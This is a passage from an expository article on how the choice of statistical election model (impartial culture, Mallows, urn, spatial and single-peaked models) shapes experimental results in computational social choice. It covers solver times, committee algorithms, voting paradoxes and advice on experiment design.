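Harmonic Borda takes more than two and a half minutes per election on impartial culture but four seconds on elections from Walsh's sampler. Dodgson's rule takes nearly the same time on both. Harmonic Borda is faster than Dodgson on every model in the table except the four-dimensional sphere, where it takes seven times as long.

Szufa and colleagues observe that Harmonic Borda takes longest to solve for elections near uniformity and gets faster further away. Near uniformity, however, closeness on the map is a poor guide to solver time. Elections from impartial culture, the circle and the spheres all lie there, but their average times range from 23 seconds to 27 minutes.

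The 27-minute average also depends heavily on one election. The dataset has only 20 elections from the four-dimensional sphere, and the hardest took five hours, more than half the total for all 20. A median would better describe a typical election.

### Which algorithm is better?

The Chamberlin–Courant rule also elects a committee, but each voter cares only about the member they rank highest. A committee's dissatisfaction is the number of candidates each voter ranks above that member, summed over all voters. Szufa and colleagues compared two fast algorithms that approximate the best committee. Sequential starts with an empty committee and repeatedly adds whichever candidate lowers dissatisfaction most. Removal starts with all the candidates and repeatedly drops the one whose removal raises dissatisfaction least. The table gives each algorithm's dissatisfaction divided by the lowest possible.

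| Model | Sequential | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Mallows | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Cube, 20 dimensions | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Cube, 10 dimensions | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Cube, 5 dimensions | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Square | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Interval | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Single-peaked (Walsh) | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Single-crossing | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Urn | 2.38 | 1.19 |

Sequential does slightly better on impartial culture and Mallows elections, the two most common choices in the literature, so a paper that used only these models would probably recommend it. A paper that used single-peaked votes or the urn would recommend Removal.

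The large gap for the urn is partly due to measuring error as a ratio. Szufa and colleagues left out elections in which some committee contains every voter's favourite, because the lowest possible dissatisfaction is then zero. That is probably why they give no figures for caterpillar elections, where about half of the voters share one favourite, a quarter share another, and so on. When a committee comes close to containing every voter's favourite, the lowest possible dissatisfaction is small, so small errors produce large ratios. For example, if voters' representatives are on average one place below their favourite under the best committee and 2.4 places below under an algorithm's committee, the ratio is 2.4. Yet the algorithm's representatives beat 96.6 candidates on average, compared with 98 for the best committee's.

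Skowron and colleagues proved that the two measures also differ in theory. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a dissatisfaction within a constant factor of the lowest possible, but fast algorithms can approximate the highest possible satisfaction as closely as desired. Satisfaction here is the number of candidates a voter ranks below their representative.

### How easily the winner changes

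The model also affects how secure a winner looks. In *On the Robustness of Winners*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020) randomly swapped neighbouring candidates in the ballots of 800 generated elections, each with 10 candidates and 100 voters. They recorded the share of all possible swaps at which the original winner's chance of winning dropped below one half. Under plurality, this threshold was low for impartial culture and high for Mallows elections with a small φ. For urn elections, it rose with α.

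The margin of victory was a weaker guide. In four elections examined closely, the plurality winner led by at most four points and was vulnerable to about half a swap per ballot. In a fifth, the winner led by only three points, but their chance of winning stayed above one half until 35% of all possible swaps were made.

### Odd and even electorates

Only 264 of the 480 elections on the map have a Condorcet winner. Nearly all elections from Walsh's sampler have one, but only about half of those from Conitzer's sampler and the interval model do. The low share for these two models seems to contradict the fact that single-peaked elections with an odd number of voters always have a Condorcet winner.

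Single-peaked elections with 100 voters can lack a Condorcet winner because the number of voters is even. Suppose the voters are ordered by where their favourites lie on the axis. If the 50th and 51st voters share a favourite, that candidate beats every rival with at least 51 votes. If not, their two favourites tie 50 to 50, and no candidate can beat all the others. Walsh's model concentrates favourites near the middle of the axis, so these two voters usually share one. Conitzer's model spreads 100 favourites evenly over 100 candidates, so the two voters' favourites often differ. With 101 voters, every one of these elections would have a Condorcet winner.

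Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, measured how often removing losing candidates changes the winner. In one setting with six candidates, this happened under Copeland's rule in 44% of elections with 50 voters but 26% of those with 51.

### Paradoxes in models and in real data

Brandt and colleagues used five models: the impartial and impartial anonymous cultures, the square, a Mallows model with φ = 0.8 and an urn with ten extra balls. They studied the effect of removing losers and how often a rule elects the Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Some rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one can elect the Condorcet loser when there is no Condorcet winner.

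The finding that voting rules rarely elect Condorcet losers hardly depends on the model. The highest rate in any setting was 2.2%, for the MaxiMin rule (which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest) with three voters and four candidates under the anonymous culture. As the electorate grows, the rate in that model falls to 0.06%. For Dodgson's rule, the rate never exceeded 0.01%.

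The team found no case in real data either. They used 314 usable PrefLib elections and 11 million small Netflix elections, according to the Guide to Experiments in COMSOC, an online database of experiments in computational social choice. With no cases in 314 elections, the true rate is probably below 1%, but the sample is too small to distinguish 0.06% from zero. The Netflix data give a much tighter bound, though only for rankings of a few films.

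Removing losers changes the winner far more often. With 1,000 voters and four candidates under the anonymous culture, it does so in 9% of elections for Copeland's rule and 33% for Borda.

Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel later used the same five models in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions* (2019) to measure how often a voter does better by not voting. With four candidates, this happened in less than 4% of elections under every model for every rule except Copeland's. With more candidates it became much more common, and which rule was most affected depended strongly on the model.

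Part of that difference may come from the parameter scales. A φ of 0.8 corresponds to a norm-φ of 0.84 with four candidates but only 0.41 with 30. The urn model with ten extra balls instead gets closer to impartial culture as candidates are added.

### A result that survives a change of model

Some findings persist when the model changes. Positive involvement requires that a winning candidate should not lose because another voter turns out and ranks that candidate first. Coombs's rule violates it. The rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places, until someone has a majority of the first places. Suppose six voters cast these ballots:

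- A > B > D > C
- C > A > D > B (two voters)
- A > D > B > C
- B > C > D > A
- C > B > A > D

B and C tie for the most last places, so both drop out, and A beats D. If a seventh voter adds the ballot A > D > C > B, B alone has the most last places, so only B drops out. C then has four of the seven first places and wins, and the new voter's ballot has made their favourite, A, lose.

In *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, Holliday and Pacuit sampled 50,000 elections for each data point, half with an even number of voters and half with an odd number. Since one voter rarely changes the result of a large election, they divided the chance that adding a voter who ranks a winner first makes that winner lose by the chance that adding a random voter does. The ratio should be zero, but it was strikingly high for several rules, especially Coombs's, and rose with the number of candidates.

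The ratios remained high when the test was repeated with five candidates under four models: impartial culture, the anonymous culture, an urn with ten extra balls, and an equal mixture of two Mallows groups with opposite centres and φ = 0.8. The high ratios are therefore not specific to impartial culture.

However, the four models are more alike than one would expect from their names. In the mixture, the two groups' preferences between any two candidates cancel out, so every head-to-head contest is an expected tie, as under impartial culture. With three candidates, the chance of a majority cycle in a large electorate is about 8.8% in both models. With five candidates, the anonymous culture is also close to impartial culture. The test therefore covers balanced electorates well, but not electorates with one shared ranking or a left–right axis. The paper mentions single-peaked preferences as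 a possible reason for a committee not to worry.

A model can also give plausible rates for individual events but be wrong about how often they occur together. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) studies elections whose ballots can be divided into two groups that would each elect the same candidate, even though that candidate loses the combined count. It compares models with 416 real elections. Whenever such a division was possible in a real election for the candidate with the fewest first places, one was also possible for the runner-up. In spatial models, the two almost never occur together.

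### What each model implies about cycles

An experiment can find majority cycles only if its model can produce them. The percentages in the table are for three candidates and very large electorates, and the proofs are in the sections on each model.

| Model | Chance of a majority cycle | What a study of cycles can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 8.8% | A high estimate, useful as a baseline |
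| Impartial anonymous culture | 6.3% | A slightly lower baseline |
| Urn | 5.8% at α = 0.2, 1.7% at α = 1 | A rate for one value of α |
| Circle or sphere | 6.3% to 8.8% | How often near-ties produce cycles |
| Mallows with one centre, φ < 1 | Tends to 0 | How many voters are needed for cycles to vanish |
| Mallows mixture | Depends on the groups | How a chosen division of voters affects cycles |
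| Square or cube, symmetric voters | Tends to 0 | How many voters are needed for cycles to vanish |
| Square or cube, asymmetric voters | Depends on their positions | How a chosen placement affects cycles |
| Interval, single-peaked, single-crossing or group-separable | 0 with an odd number of voters | Nothing about how common cycles are |

Condorcet-consistent rules always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, so they can disagree only when there is none. Large Mallows elections have a Condorcet winner, as do large square and cube elections with symmetric voters, so these rules all agree on them. An experiment that finds perfect agreement on such elections only confirms a property of the model.

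Voting rules often disagree under impartial culture, especially with many candidates. This makes the model useful for finding cases where the rules differ, but it exaggerates how much the choice of rule matters. Real ballots give a better estimate of how often the rules differ in practice, although more than 99% of the real ranked-choice elections that McCune and Wilson studied have a Condorcet winner.

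### Designing an experiment

The first decision is whether the experiment aims for coverage, realism or a worst case.

1. For coverage, use many different families, including structured ones that look unrealistic, such as caterpillar elections. Draw norm-φ rather than φ uniformly, and include both single-peaked samplers.
2. For realism, start with real ballots that match the question, then add models in the ranges that fit PrefLib. Choose a realistic size too. In their guide, Boehmer and colleagues associate political elections with at most 20 candidates and at least 2,000 voters, and votes within institutions with at most 30 candidates and 30 to 2,000 voters.
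3. For a worst case, find out which model is worst for the quantity in question. Impartial culture plays that role for cycles, but the four-dimensional sphere was the hardest model for Harmonic Borda and the caterpillar for Dodgson.

Experiments should vary one thing at a time. When adding candidates, the experimenter has to choose whether to hold φ or norm-φ constant, and the number of voters should stay odd or stay even throughout. Switching from impartial culture to the interval model changes both the amount of agreement and the structure of the votes. Adding a Mallows model whose φ gives the same agreement index as the interval model helps separate the two effects.

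The number of elections should match the precision needed. For an event that occurs about half the time, 1,000 elections give a margin of error of about three percentage points, and 50,000 give less than half a point. Estimating rare events or running times with extreme outliers takes more elections.

Some of the elections are worth inspecting before use. Boehmer and colleagues recommend drawing a "microscope" map of a single election whenever the data come from a new source. Each disc on the map is a ballot, its size shows how many voters cast it, and similar ballots lie close together. A large bloc of identical ballots from an urn model, or two opposed groups from a Mallows mixture, is visible immediately.

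A test with three candidates can catch mistakes in the parameter scale. A Mallows sampler with φ = 0.5 should produce the central ranking 38% of the time. If it produces that ranking 46% of the time, the program is treating 0.5 as norm-φ. An urn model's parameter also needs checking, because it can mean either a number of extra balls or a multiple of m!.

A report on an experiment should let someone else generate the same kind of elections. The database behind Guide to Experiments in COMSOC records the model, its parameters, the numbers of candidates and voters, the number of elections and the motivation. For example, it lists a million elections under the anonymous culture for the 2019 no-show study, with up to 30 candidates and 50 voters. The guide's team could not work out such details for some papers. The random seed, software version and tie-breaking method are also worth reporting.

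### The survey's advice and its software

Boehmer and colleagues published their guide with prefsampling, a Python package that implements the most popular models for ranked and approval ballots. Researchers who use it don't have to write their own samplers, and their experiments are easier to repeat, but they still have to choose the models and parameters.

The guide says that no model is objectively the best. For realistic elections in general, it suggests normalised Mallows models, urns with low contagion and Euclidean models with two or more dimensions. It also recommends real data, impartial culture as a baseline, and structured models for revealing effects that are otherwise hard to spot.

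Some of this advice rests on firm results. Evenly spaced values of φ provably cover the range of disagreement unevenly when there are many candidates, and Walsh's and Conitzer's samplers produce different elections. The list of realistic models is more of a judgment, because it relies on where real elections fall on maps, and their positions depend on the distance used and on how researchers complete short ballots. Elections that are close on a map may still differ in the quantity being studied, as the solver times near uniformity illustrate.
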